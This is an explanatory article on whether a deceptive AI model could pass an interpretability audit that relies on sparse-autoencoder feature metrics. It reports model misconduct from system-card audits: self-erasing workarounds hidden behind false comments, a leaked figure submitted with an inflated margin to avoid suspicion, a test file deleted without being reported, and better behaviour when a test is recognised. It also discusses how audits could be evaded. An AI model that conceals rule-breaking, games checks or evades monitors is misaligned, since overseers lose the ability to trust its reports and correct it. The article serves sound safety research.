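# Could a Deceptive Model Pass an Interpretability Audit That Relies on Feature Metrics?

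## What an interpretability audit examines and what it means to pass

An interpretability audit examines an AI model's internal workings, before or during use, for signs of unwanted aims or behaviour. Most safety testing is black-box, meaning that testers give the model inputs and read its outputs. An interpretability audit is white-box, so auditors can also see the numbers the model computes in between. They look there mainly because a model might be deceptive, meaning that it pursues an aim its developers do not want and behaves in ways that keep them from noticing. Such a model could do well on any test of its behaviour, since doing well helps it go unnoticed. But its aim has to affect the computation somewhere, and auditors might find it there.

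### Activations, features and the sparse autoencoder

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called an activation. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because each tends to be high for a mix of unrelated inputs. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations that the model uses to represent something, such as a language, a kind of programming error or the idea of a secret. They usually assume that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength.

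A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but a model has far more than d features to represent. It can fit them in by using directions that overlap a little, which researchers call superposition. For example, three features, A, B and C, can share two dimensions if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. If only A is present, at strength 1, the reading along A is 1 and the readings along B and C are −0.5, which a cut-off at zero removes. If A and B are both present at strength 1, the overlap reduces the readings along A and B to 0.5 each. This interference does little harm as long as most features are absent from most tokens. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of almost perpendicular directions.

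A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to undo this packing. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and each entry is a latent. Write x for the activation, f for the list of latent strengths and x̂ for the reconstruction. An encoder matrix E and a decoder matrix D, with offsets a and b, then give, in the standard form:

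f = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)

x̂ = Df + b

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is the direction belonging to one latent, and there are many more columns than dimensions. Training adjusts E, D, a and b to minimise the following loss, averaged over a large sample of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The squared term penalises reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce. The sum penalises using many latents at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Training also holds the columns of D at a fixed length, because otherwise it could reduce the penalty just by shrinking f and scaling up D. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the few largest entries of f.

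The loss has no term for meaning or deception. After training, a researcher, or more often another language model, reads the passages where a latent is most active and writes a short label for it, such as "security bypass". The latent may or may not match a feature of the model. Feature metrics are scores meant to measure how good the SAE or its latents are, such as reconstruction error or how well the labels predict where latents are active.

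### One audit from start to finish

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company offered only to selected partners, contains about thirty pages of white-box analysis. A system card is a developer's published report on a new model's abilities and risks. The auditors, who were Anthropic's own staff, trained an SAE on one layer about two thirds of the way through the network. They used a snapshot of the model from post-training, the phase that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

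Nobody can read every latent in a large dictionary, so the auditors began with a list of concepts: reward hacking (gaming a task's score instead of doing the task), unsafe behaviour, deception, awareness of being tested, and distress. An automated pipeline built sets of contrasting examples for these concepts, and the auditors used the examples to find the matching latents. They added other latents they had noticed while reading individual transcripts.

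Next, the auditors periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and recorded each chosen latent's highest activation in each transcript. The pipeline flagged a transcript if that maximum reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Using the maximum was sensible because strong activation on one token in ten thousand barely changes an average. A pipeline built on Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The auditors discarded clusters where a latent was active for a harmless reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a villain's lines, and read the most worrying of the rest by hand.

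A threshold of this kind always flags something. If new transcripts resemble the calibration set, about one in a hundred will exceed it for any given latent. A conclusion that nothing is wrong therefore comes from people judging the flagged cases they read, not from the threshold, and it covers only the concepts on the list.

In this instance the pipeline did find bad episodes. In one, a "strategic manipulation" latent was active while the model searched a file system for the files that would score its work. In another, latents labelled "security bypass" and "snooping and stealthy investigation" were active when the model could not finish a browser task with the tools it had and found an unapproved way to run commands. Anthropic presents these as examples out of many more, but gives no count of them and no estimate of how many bad episodes the pipeline missed.

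The findings on concealment come from two sessions in which earlier versions of the model broke a rule and then covered it up. In one, the model worked around a limit on which files it could edit and made the workaround erase itself. In a code comment, it gave an innocent reason for the erasure, which was to keep later file comparisons clean. Latents for strategic manipulation and for concealed or deceptive actions were active at the time. The auditors also used an activation verbalizer, a version of the model that Anthropic trained to turn a single activation into a plain-language summary. It described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". The verbalizer, which appears to be a forerunner of Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, can invent details, so the auditors gave weight mainly to concepts that recurred over several tokens.

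In the other session, the model was told not to read certain database records, but it wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer to its task. No worrying latent was active when it wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Once the answer appeared, latents for cheating and for holding privileged information became strongly active. The model submitted the leaked figure and widened its margin of error to avoid looking suspicious.

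Examining the model's internals added quite a lot in the file-editing case, because the code comment offered a plausible excuse and the activations contradicted it. In the database case, anyone reading the transcript could have caught the cover-up, because the model had written in its visible reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". In both cases, the auditors examined a transcript in which the model's actions already showed the cover-up, which is easier than finding one with no prior lead. A separate automated monitor, not the SAE, produced the estimate that cover-ups happened in fewer than one in a million transcripts of Claude Code (Anthropic's programming tool).

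A latent's label can also mislead about what the latent does. The auditors tested this by steering: adding a latent's direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, and observing how behaviour changes. In a session where the model had searched for credentials, subtracting the "unsafe and risky code" direction made it continue the task by ordinary means. Adding the direction also reduced the searching, because the model stopped and refused the task as unsafe. High activation of an alarming latent may therefore accompany either misconduct or a refusal to engage in it.

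The remaining large finding was unspoken awareness of being tested, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. The auditors removed scenarios that mentioned testing and applied the verbalizer at the start of each of the model's replies. They found no sign of awareness in 83.0% of replies, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and awareness in 7.6%, mostly without any mention of it in the text. The figure in the card's summary is "about 29%" of transcripts because it counts separate conversations instead of replies, and 71.3% of conversations showed no unspoken awareness, which leaves 28.7%. The share rises to a majority when counted by full investigation, each of which can contain several conversations, though Anthropic thinks that closing "debrief" conversations may inflate it. In 465 transcripts of real internal use, only seven of about 2,700 replies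 showed any unspoken awareness.

As a cross-check, the auditors built a probe, a simple classifier on activations that detects one concept. It was noisy, and its results correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's, so at least one of the two was also measuring something other than the intended concept. Steering an earlier version of the model away from test awareness gave a more reliable result. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mostly through compliance with harmful requests, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

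In one episode, the model was told to make failing tests pass without modifying the test files. It deleted a test file that its fix had broken and did not mention this in its report. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to how a grader would view the deletion on roughly a tenth of the tokens. The SAE showed a latent for knowingly breaking rules, but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer in this case and suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned the relevant latent. An auditor with only the SAE would have reported no sign of grader awareness.

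Anthropic concluded overall that the model had no significant coherent misaligned goals. It based this conclusion on behavioural tests, reviews of training data, reports from pilot users and white-box analysis of the model's internals, which used early versions of the model rather than the final one. Before allowing wide internal use, Anthropic had also run about a dozen quick assessments over 24 hours, and these found no evidence of such goals. The most worrying behaviours were discovered only later, during monitored use.

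### How the practice began and where it stands

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes what was, as far as the company knew, the first white-box audit of a frontier model before release. The auditors trained an SAE on a middle layer and compared an early post-training snapshot with the final model to find which latents had become more active on each of several sets of prompts. The SAE presumably had more than a million latents, since one in the report is numbered 1,016,802. Latents for fake or fictional content stood out among those whose activity increased most on prompts designed to tempt the model into misconduct.

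The auditors then tested whether this affected the model's behaviour. The model misbehaved on none of 100 such prompts, but over 80% of its outputs mentioned that it seemed to be in a test. When the auditors suppressed directions related to that awareness, the misconduct rate rose to as much as 8–9% for some of them, while suppressing ten random latents produced no misconduct. The model's good score on those prompts therefore depended in part on recognising them as artificial.

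The same comparison found no latents for deception or secrecy. Anthropic took this as mild reassurance and called the experiments "far from airtight". That caution is justified because comparing snapshots reveals only changes, so it would miss a secrecy latent that was equally active in both. The auditors also averaged activations over tokens, which hides brief activations.

Anthropic has continued this practice, and the later card for Claude Opus 4.7 has a white-box section similar to the one for Mythos Preview. In September 2026, however, Anthropic changed its overall judgement because of behaviour. It raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

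OpenAI and Google also rely on behavioural evidence, at least in what they have published on this question. A revision to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The tests it discusses include a honeypot, a scenario that tempts the model to misbehave, and a search of the model's written reasoning for talk of grading. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team lists auditing for misalignment among its purposes, but the team no longer concentrates on SAEs. Google's sabotage audit, *Gram* (2026), put Gemini models through 17 simulated deployments and found misbehaviour in about 2–3% of runs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes activation probes that Google developed for live use, but their purpose is to catch users who ask for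 help with cyberattacks, not to find hidden aims in the model.

### Grading the dictionary and clearing the model

Public documents show no developer passing a model because its SAE scored well. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, Anthropic used feature metrics only to judge whether an SAE trained on one snapshot could be used on the others. It inferred that it could, because reconstruction error and sparsity (how few latents are active at once) stayed stable across snapshots. The white-box section on Mythos Preview reports no quality score for its SAE.

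Feature metrics affect the verdict indirectly. Good average scores make an auditor willing to trust the latents. If those latents don't activate, that suggests nothing alarming is going on, and the auditor passes the model. The metrics support only the decision to trust the latents, because they evaluate the dictionary and not the model. The verdict on the model can therefore be wrong even when the dictionary deserves its scores.

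A high average score can hide an SAE's complete failure on the transcripts that matter most to an audit. Suppose an SAE captures 90% of the variation in ordinary activations but none of it in the one transcript per million where a model covers something up. If all transcripts are the same length, its average score is 89.99991%, and no one would notice the difference from 90%.

The auditor needs to know how likely a deceptive model is to get a clean result. Suppose there is a 10% chance before the audit that the model is deceptive, and that non-deceptive models get a clean result 95% of the time. If deceptive models get one only 5% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance that the model is deceptive from 10% to about 0.6%. If they get one 60% of the time, it lowers that chance only to about 6.6%. Reconstruction error doesn't measure how often deceptive models get a clean result, so someone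 has to run the audit on models already known to be deceptive to find out.

A deceptive model might pass an audit because the tool can't detect the behaviour. The missing latent for grader awareness appears to be an example, if the verbalizer's output was accurate. An audit can also miss the behaviour because of its design, when the relevant computation happens in a layer without an SAE or involves a concept that isn't on the list.

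Training may instead have removed the visible sign of a behaviour without removing the behaviour. Anthropic says it never used latent activations as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview, which is the right precaution. But it did sometimes fix training problems that the monitoring had found, which is a weaker form of the same pressure. The card also mentions an incident that may have affected how the model uses its written reasoning, and points to a section of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on "Goodharting", the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people optimise for it. In Sonnet 4.5, latents for harmful AI personas became less active during post-training, and Anthropic read the drop as a hint of real improvement. That may well be right, but the same drop would appear if training had weakened those latents and left the disposition in some other form.

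The last possibility is that the model hides the evidence by computing in a way that the auditors' tools don't detect. This is harder than keeping a secret in its text. In the cover-ups that Anthropic analysed, the activations revealed what the model's explanations left out, so those versions were not hiding that information in their activations during those sessions. But the sample could hardly have included a model that concealed both its conduct and its activations, because the auditors chose sessions in which the cover-up was already visible in the model's actions.

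## What each feature metric measures

Most of the feature metrics in common use are in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight metrics for SAEs. The suite measures how accurately an SAE reproduces activations, how well a language model can label its latents, and how well the latents match and separate concepts that researchers chose in advance. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues ran it on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, which they had trained on two small open models. Nobody has a list of the features that a language model really uses, so every metric is a proxy for checking the dictionary against such a list.

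### Reconstruction and sparsity

Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) defines it over N tokens as follows, where x̄ is the mean activation:

EV = 1 − Σₙ‖xₙ − x̂ₙ‖² / Σₙ‖xₙ − x̄‖²

Variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for an SAE that outputs the mean activation for every token, and negative for an SAE that does worse than that. A high score shows that the missing part of the activations is small on the text tested. It can't show that the missing part is unimportant, because the formula measures only the squared length of the errors, not how the model uses what is missing.

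Both sums also run over all tokens, so good results on most of them can hide bad results on the rest. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, trained an SAE with an explained variance of 0.77 overall and −184 on the quarter of tokens with the longest activations. Part of that gap arises because they divided the quarter's error by the variation within the quarter, which is far smaller than the variation across all tokens.

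Definitions differ between papers too. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the variance of the error instead of its squared length, so an SAE whose reconstructions were all off by the same vector would not be penalized.

L0 is the mean number of active latents per token:

L0 = (1/N) Σₙ (number of latents i with fₙᵢ > 0)

L0 values between 20 and 200 are typical, in dictionaries with thousands to millions of latents. A low L0 means a person has few latents to read for each token, but those latents may not stand for anything. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1 by having a separate latent for every activation, which would explain nothing. At the other extreme, principal component analysis, which re-expresses data along new axes, also reconstructs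 perfectly, but nearly every component is active on every token. Researchers therefore report L0 together with a measure of reconstruction.

Loss recovered tests whether the missing part matters to the model's predictions. Researchers run the model on some text, replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, and let the later layers continue from there. They then measure the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The unit is the nat. Write H_orig for the normal loss, H_SAE for the loss with reconstructions, and H_zero for the loss when zeros replace the activations:

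Loss recovered = (H_SAE − H_zero) / (H_orig − H_zero)

A score of 1 means that the replacement did not raise the average loss, and 0 means that it raised the loss as much as setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the activations raises the loss so much that a replacement can score close to 1 and still noticeably worsen the model's predictions. For example, if the normal loss is 2.5 nats and the loss with zeroed activations is 12.5, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a loss of 2.6 nats, so the model typically gives the correct token about 10% less probability than before.

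The choice of text limits what the score can show. SAEBench uses 3,200 passages of 128 tokens each from web pages, or about 410,000 tokens. A high score therefore shows that the SAE keeps most of what the model needs to predict short pieces of web text. But the activations that matter in an audit may come from the model's own actions, thousands of tokens into a programming session.

SAEBench also has a version based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the model's whole set of predictions before and after the replacement, so it also registers changes in the probabilities of tokens that didn't come next:

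KL score = (KL_zero − KL_SAE) / KL_zero

### Automated interpretability

An automated interpretability score measures how well a language model can use a written label to predict where a latent is active. The method was first used on individual neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 read passages where a neuron of the older model GPT-2 was active and write a short explanation of the neuron. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation at each token from the explanation alone. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they have no linear relation. Just over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8.

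Simulation is expensive because the language model has to make a prediction for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced two tests that cost at most a fifth as much. In detection, a judge model reads the label and a mix of passages, then decides which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether the latent is active on those tokens. A label that names the right words but the wrong contexts can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate 81 labels. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the human ratings, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

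A label can be too broad or too narrow. The research group EleutherAI gives the example, in a blog post, of a latent that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad because it covers every real activation but also predicts many false ones. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses the activations after "won't". According to EleutherAI, simulation scoring favours labels that are too broad. Researchers usually simulate only passages where the latent is active, so a broad label has few chances to be wrong.

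SAEBench uses detection. It randomly picks 1,000 latents, excluding dead ones (those almost never active), and gives the judge 14 passages for each. Ten passages are random, and the latent is active in the other four. A judge that always answered "inactive" would be right on about 10 of the 14, for a score of about 0.71. The usual scores are less impressive against that baseline. For example, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports 0.839 for one of Google's public SAEs.

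A high interpretability score shows that the passages activating a latent have something in common that a short label can express. An auditor who relies on a "deception" latent as an alarm also needs it to activate on all such passages, which a high score doesn't show. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new passages resembling the ones that activate a latent, and counted how many of them activated it. Of 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor resemblance doesn't explain these results, since people judged 79% of the new passages that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating passages. The 6% share is modest, but Tian and colleagues could test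 only latents with at least 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens, which excluded rarer latents that might be the ones of interest in an audit.

The score also depends on the quality of the label as well as the latent, so a clear latent gets a low score if the language model describes it badly. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) avoids labels. A judge reads five passages, four of which activate a latent, and has to pick the one that doesn't. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 latents and averaged 64%, and Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs.

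All of these tests concern when a latent is active, not what it does. When OpenAI announced the neuron work, it warned that even a high-scoring explanation could fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it only describes a correlation. Paulo and colleagues therefore added an intervention score. They steer the model with a latent and check whether a language model assigns the latent's label a higher probability given the resulting text than given ordinary output. Latents with poor fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test on average, so some latents that look meaningless from their inputs have a recognisable effect on the output.

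### Tests with known concepts

Sparse probing measures whether a few latents are enough to recognise a concept. Researchers collect passages with and without the concept and average each latent's activation over each passage. They then select the k latents whose averages differ most between the two groups and train a simple classifier on those latents alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new passages. With k = 1, the test is whether a single latent matches the concept. SAEBench has 35 such tasks, which cover professions, product reviews, news topics, human languages and programming languages. A later version of the test, sae-probes, has 113.

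A high score shows that the dictionary has latents for the concepts in the tasks, but it is not direct evidence about any other concept. An auditor could add a task for concealment, but would first need many labelled examples of a model actually concealing something. The averaging can also hide brief activations, as in the Sonnet 4.5 audit.

The absorption metric looks for a particular kind of gap. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with a "pig" latent can save an active latent by keeping its "mammal" latent off whenever the animal is a pig. The "mammal" latent then has an exception that its label doesn't mention. SAEBench measures this on spelling. For each first letter, researchers train a probe with direction p and find the main latents for that letter. They then add up how much each active latent, with strength fᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ, contributes along p:

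Absorption = Σ_other fᵢ(dᵢ·p) / (Σ_other fᵢ(dᵢ·p) + Σ_main fᵢ(dᵢ·p))

The absorption score is 0 for words where the main latents account for the whole signal, and SAEBench averages it over the words that the probe classifies correctly. Low absorption is a good sign, but the test covers only first letters. It doesn't show whether a general "deception" latent stays off when a more specific latent covers the case.

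RAVEL tests whether researchers can use latents to change one fact in the model without changing others. The model processes the words "Paris" and "Tokyo", and a training procedure selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. Ideally, the model's output then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The cause score is the rate at which the intended fact changes, the isolation score is the rate at which the other facts stay the same, and the overall score is the average of the two. For the same public SAE, Chanin reports a cause score of 0.676 and an isolation score of 0.736, which average 0.706. A method that learns the relevant directions from labelled data, without an SAE, scores 0.87.

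RAVEL provides stronger evidence than a label because it changes the model's output. A high score shows that the latents selectively affect the model's output about cities and Nobel laureates. The tester has to specify the intended change in advance, so the procedure can't find an aim that nobody suspects.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether different classes depend on different latents. Researchers train one probe for each class, such as "dentist" or "attorney", and find the latents that matter most to each. They then set one class's latents to zero and see which probes get worse. If Aⱼ is the normal accuracy of the probe for class j, and Aᵢⱼ is its accuracy without the latents for class i, then:

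TPP = mean of (Aⱼ − Aᵢⱼ) over i = j, minus mean of (Aⱼ − Aᵢⱼ) over i ≠ j

If removing the "dentist" latents lowers the accuracy of the dentist probe by 35 percentage points and that of every other probe by 2 points, and the other classes show the same pattern, TPP is 0.33.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) begins with a probe that has learned the wrong lesson. Researchers train it to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it relies partly on gender. They set the latents most associated with gender to zero and test the probe on a balanced group:

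SCR = (A_after − A_before) / (A_ideal − A_before)

A_ideal is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended concept. If accuracy rises from 65% to 75% and A_ideal is 95%, SCR is 0.33. A high score on either TPP or SCR shows that the dictionary keeps information about two concepts in separate latents. Neither test runs the rest of the model, so neither can show that the model uses that information.

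The eighth metric, unlearning, measures how far researchers can lower a model's accuracy on questions about dangerous biology by setting some latents to negative values. The changes count only if accuracy on unrelated questions stays above 99%. A high score shows control over a known body of knowledge, which researchers again have to specify in advance.

### A rare feature, metric by metric

Suppose a model has a feature for hiding a mistake from its user. The feature is active on 1 in 100,000 tokens of the evaluation text, and on those tokens it accounts for 20% of the variation in the activations. The SAE has no latent for the feature and loses that 20% completely. Suppose also that the total variation on those tokens is average, and that the SAE reproduces everything else as well as it would if it had the latent.

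Explained variance then falls by 0.2 × 0.00001, or 0.000002, so a score of 0.9 becomes 0.899998. If the activations on those tokens varied ten times as much as usual, the fall would be only 0.00002. If a complete dictionary used one more latent on each of those tokens, its L0 would be 0.00001 higher.

Suppose the omission raises the loss by 3 nats on each of those tokens and doesn't change it elsewhere. This is a severe local failure, since the model assigns the correct next token only a twentieth of its former probability. The mean loss rises by 3 × 0.00001, or 0.00003 nats. With the 10-nat range used earlier, loss recovered falls by 0.000003.

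Nobody could detect a change that small. SAEBench's sample of 410,000 tokens would contain about four of the relevant tokens. If the per-token difference in loss between two SAEs had a standard deviation of only 0.1 nats, and tokens were independent, the standard error of the mean difference would be about 0.00016 nats, which is five times the effect.

Sparse probing, absorption, RAVEL, TPP, SCR and unlearning wouldn't change at all, assuming that the feature plays no part in their tasks.

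Automated interpretability has nothing to score when the latent doesn't exist, so take a better SAE, in which five of 65,536 latents do represent the behaviour. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, scored 100 random latents per SAE. If every latent has the same chance of selection, a sample of that size includes at least one of the five with this probability:

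1 − (1 − 100/65,536)⁵ ≈ 0.0076

The chance of sampling a particular latent is about 0.8%, and SAEBench's sample of 1,000 raises it to about 7.4%. Even if the latent is sampled, it can change the average of 1,000 scores by at most 0.001. But Chanin estimates that two SAEs must differ by at least 0.016 on this metric for a single comparison to be meaningful.

The calculation also assumes that the five latents are in the pool. *Beyond SAEs* counts a latent as dead if it is active on fewer than one token in a million. A perfect latent for a behaviour found on one token in ten million would therefore count as dead, and a sample of live latents would exclude it. The number of latents that look dead depends heavily on the text. Paulo and colleagues ran an SAE with 131,000 latents on 10 million tokens in passages of 256 tokens, and 15% of the latents were never active, compared with only 1% on text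 closer to the SAE's training data.

An average over ordinary text therefore carries almost no information about rare behaviour. This doesn't require deception, since the numbers would be the same for a feature that represented an obscure chess opening. Reporting percentiles as well as the mean, as *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* does, wouldn't help much, because the highest percentile that paper routinely reports is the 90th and the tokens in the example are the rarest 0.001%. Choosing different text would help more, but the auditor would have to know which text to choose. In transcripts where the feature was active on 1 token in 100, explained variance would fall by 0.002 and the mean loss would rise by 0.03 nats.

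The same arithmetic applies to training, because an SAE learns by minimising an average loss, and giving a latent to a rare feature barely lowers that average. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, make this argument with safety in mind and propose a training loss that gives more weight to the examples an SAE handles worst. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes an image-model SAE trained on bird photographs that learned no dedicated latent for purple underparts, which very few of the birds had.

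### What the metrics are for

Nobody designed these metrics to certify a model. Karvonen and colleagues designed their suite to compare SAEs trained on the same model, and they advise against combining the results into a single score. The suite has been useful for such comparisons. Matryoshka, an SAE design that learns nested dictionaries from coarse to fine, does slightly worse than its rivals on loss recovered but best on absorption and RAVEL, so a researcher who looked only at reconstruction would have overlooked it.

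Chanin's audit of the suite suggests that the metrics only partly do this. Their rankings of four very different SAEs agreed moderately, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. For four similar SAEs, the average was 0.08, close to no agreement. Only 7 of 34 scores could reliably distinguish the similar SAEs: four measures of reconstruction, two versions of sae-probes, and RAVEL's overall score. TPP and SCR scores often got worse during training, and Chanin recommends dropping both metrics.

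Sparse probing and automated interpretability are also limited because they use only the latent strengths f and ignore the decoder D. When Chanin shuffled the columns of D, giving each latent the wrong direction, both scores stayed the same to within noise. An auditor who steers a model with those directions therefore can't use either score to check that they are right.

Two dictionaries can also get nearly the same scores on the usual metrics while containing different latents. Naihin and Stambler compared a standard SAE with one whose encoder is less sensitive to the length of an activation. Explained variance was 0.770 for the standard SAE and 0.771 for the other, their scores for preserving the model's predictions differed by at most 0.001, and a language model judged about a fifth of the latents in each to be interpretable. On sparse probing with a single latent, however, the standard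 SAE scored 66.7% and the other 81.3%, mostly because the standard one had not learned many of the relevant latents. Sparse probing revealed this difference because the test had labels for the concepts involved. If the missing latents had been for concealment, which isn't among the test's concepts, the two dictionaries would have looked equally good.

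## Whether the scores would look the same with nothing to find

An auditor who receives good feature metrics should first ask what scores the same tests would give if there were nothing meaningful to find. Researchers check this by running the tests on a null model, in which random numbers replace some or all of the learned content. If the null model scores about as well as the original, the score doesn't depend on the content they replaced.

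An auditor can test a score by randomizing either the language model or the SAE. Randomizing the language model tests whether the score depends on anything the model learned in training. Randomizing the SAE while leaving the model intact tests whether the score depends on anything the SAE learned about that model. An auditor needs both tests because a hidden aim is something a model learned, and an SAE can reveal it only if the SAE has learned to represent it.

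### Interpretable latents from random networks

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model. They used Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained the same type of SAE on five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- the model with Gaussian noise in place of every weight matrix, matched to the mean and variance of the trained weights;
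- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept (the table that gives each token its starting vector);
- a control, in which the trained model receives a fresh random vector each time a token occurs, so that no word has a consistent vector.

For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents, had Llama 3.1 70B label them, and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing. The score is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

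In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near chance. The trained and random networks were also much closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the control. The result held when Heap and colleagues used ten times as much SAE training data on two of the models, and when they varied the dictionary size on another. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that its SAEs explained about the same share of variance in a trained and an untrained Pythia-70m.

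The gap in interpretability between trained and random models was wider at small sizes, where the random models scored relatively poorly. Earlier work on a one-layer transformer also found a clear difference between trained and random weights. The gap narrowed as the models grew, which is a problem for anyone auditing a large model. But the largest model tested, at 6.9 billion parameters, is small compared with the models developers now audit, and the trend may not continue.

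This test doesn't work for loss recovered, because a random network predicts text so badly that replacing its activations with reconstructions makes no meaningful difference to the loss.

### Why a random network passes

Text already has structure before any layer processes it. Each token has a fixed vector, and a random layer still turns the same input into the same output every time. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few directions out of many:

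x = Dz + ε

Here z is a list of strengths, most of them zero, and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives:

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the same few entries of z are active, so an SAE can find them much as before. Real networks also have nonlinear steps. Heap and colleagues rely on small simulations for those, which suggest that random networks preserve this sparse structure and may add to it. They leave open whether preserving or adding matters more.

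The resulting latents are mostly detectors for single tokens, which a language model can easily label. The labels can sound much more abstract than what the latents detect. One latent from a fully randomised Pythia-6.9b is labelled "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". In its top examples, it is active only on the token "Stark", as in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark.

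An auditor should worry about the same confusion in a trained model. A latent labeled "deception" might respond to the concept, or only to the word and a few related words. In the second case, a model that hid a mistake without using any of those words would not activate the latent, and the auditor would be falsely reassured.

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that helps. For each latent, they took its top examples and computed the share pₜ of the latent's total activation that fell on each distinct token t. The entropy of those shares measures how widely the latent's activity is spread over the vocabulary:

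H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A latent active only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose through the layers, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks, it tended to be lower and did not rise.

High entropy alone doesn't distinguish a trained network, because the control, whose latents were active on nothing in particular, also had consistently high entropy. In the random networks, latents that responded to many different tokens tended to have poor labels. Only the trained model had latents that were active on many different tokens and also had labels that predicted their activity well. Heap and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, and entropy is only a rough stand-in for abstractness. But entropy is practical to use because an auditor can compute it for a single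 latent, such as the one serving as an alarm.

A deceptive aim would be a product of training, so a score that comes out the same without training can't show that the SAE's dictionary captured anything training produced. Heap and colleagues raise the point that a random network does compute something, if only by passing along the structure of its input, and that an SAE which describes this is working correctly. This is a fair defence of the SAE, since the latents really are interpretable.

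### Random dictionaries on a real network

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) restricts the SAE and leaves the language model unchanged. Its main tests compare ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds, all trained on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with dictionaries of 73,728 latents. A frozen decoder gives each latent a fixed random direction, so training can only adjust when the latent is active. A frozen encoder uses fixed random weights to determine what each latent responds to, so training adjusts only the threshold and the direction. A soft-frozen decoder lets the directions move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

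The headline result is that these baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability against 0.90 for full training, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. The interpretability test used equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so guessing would have scored 0.5. The full results for BatchTopK, an SAE design that keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of tokens, are more mixed:

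| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

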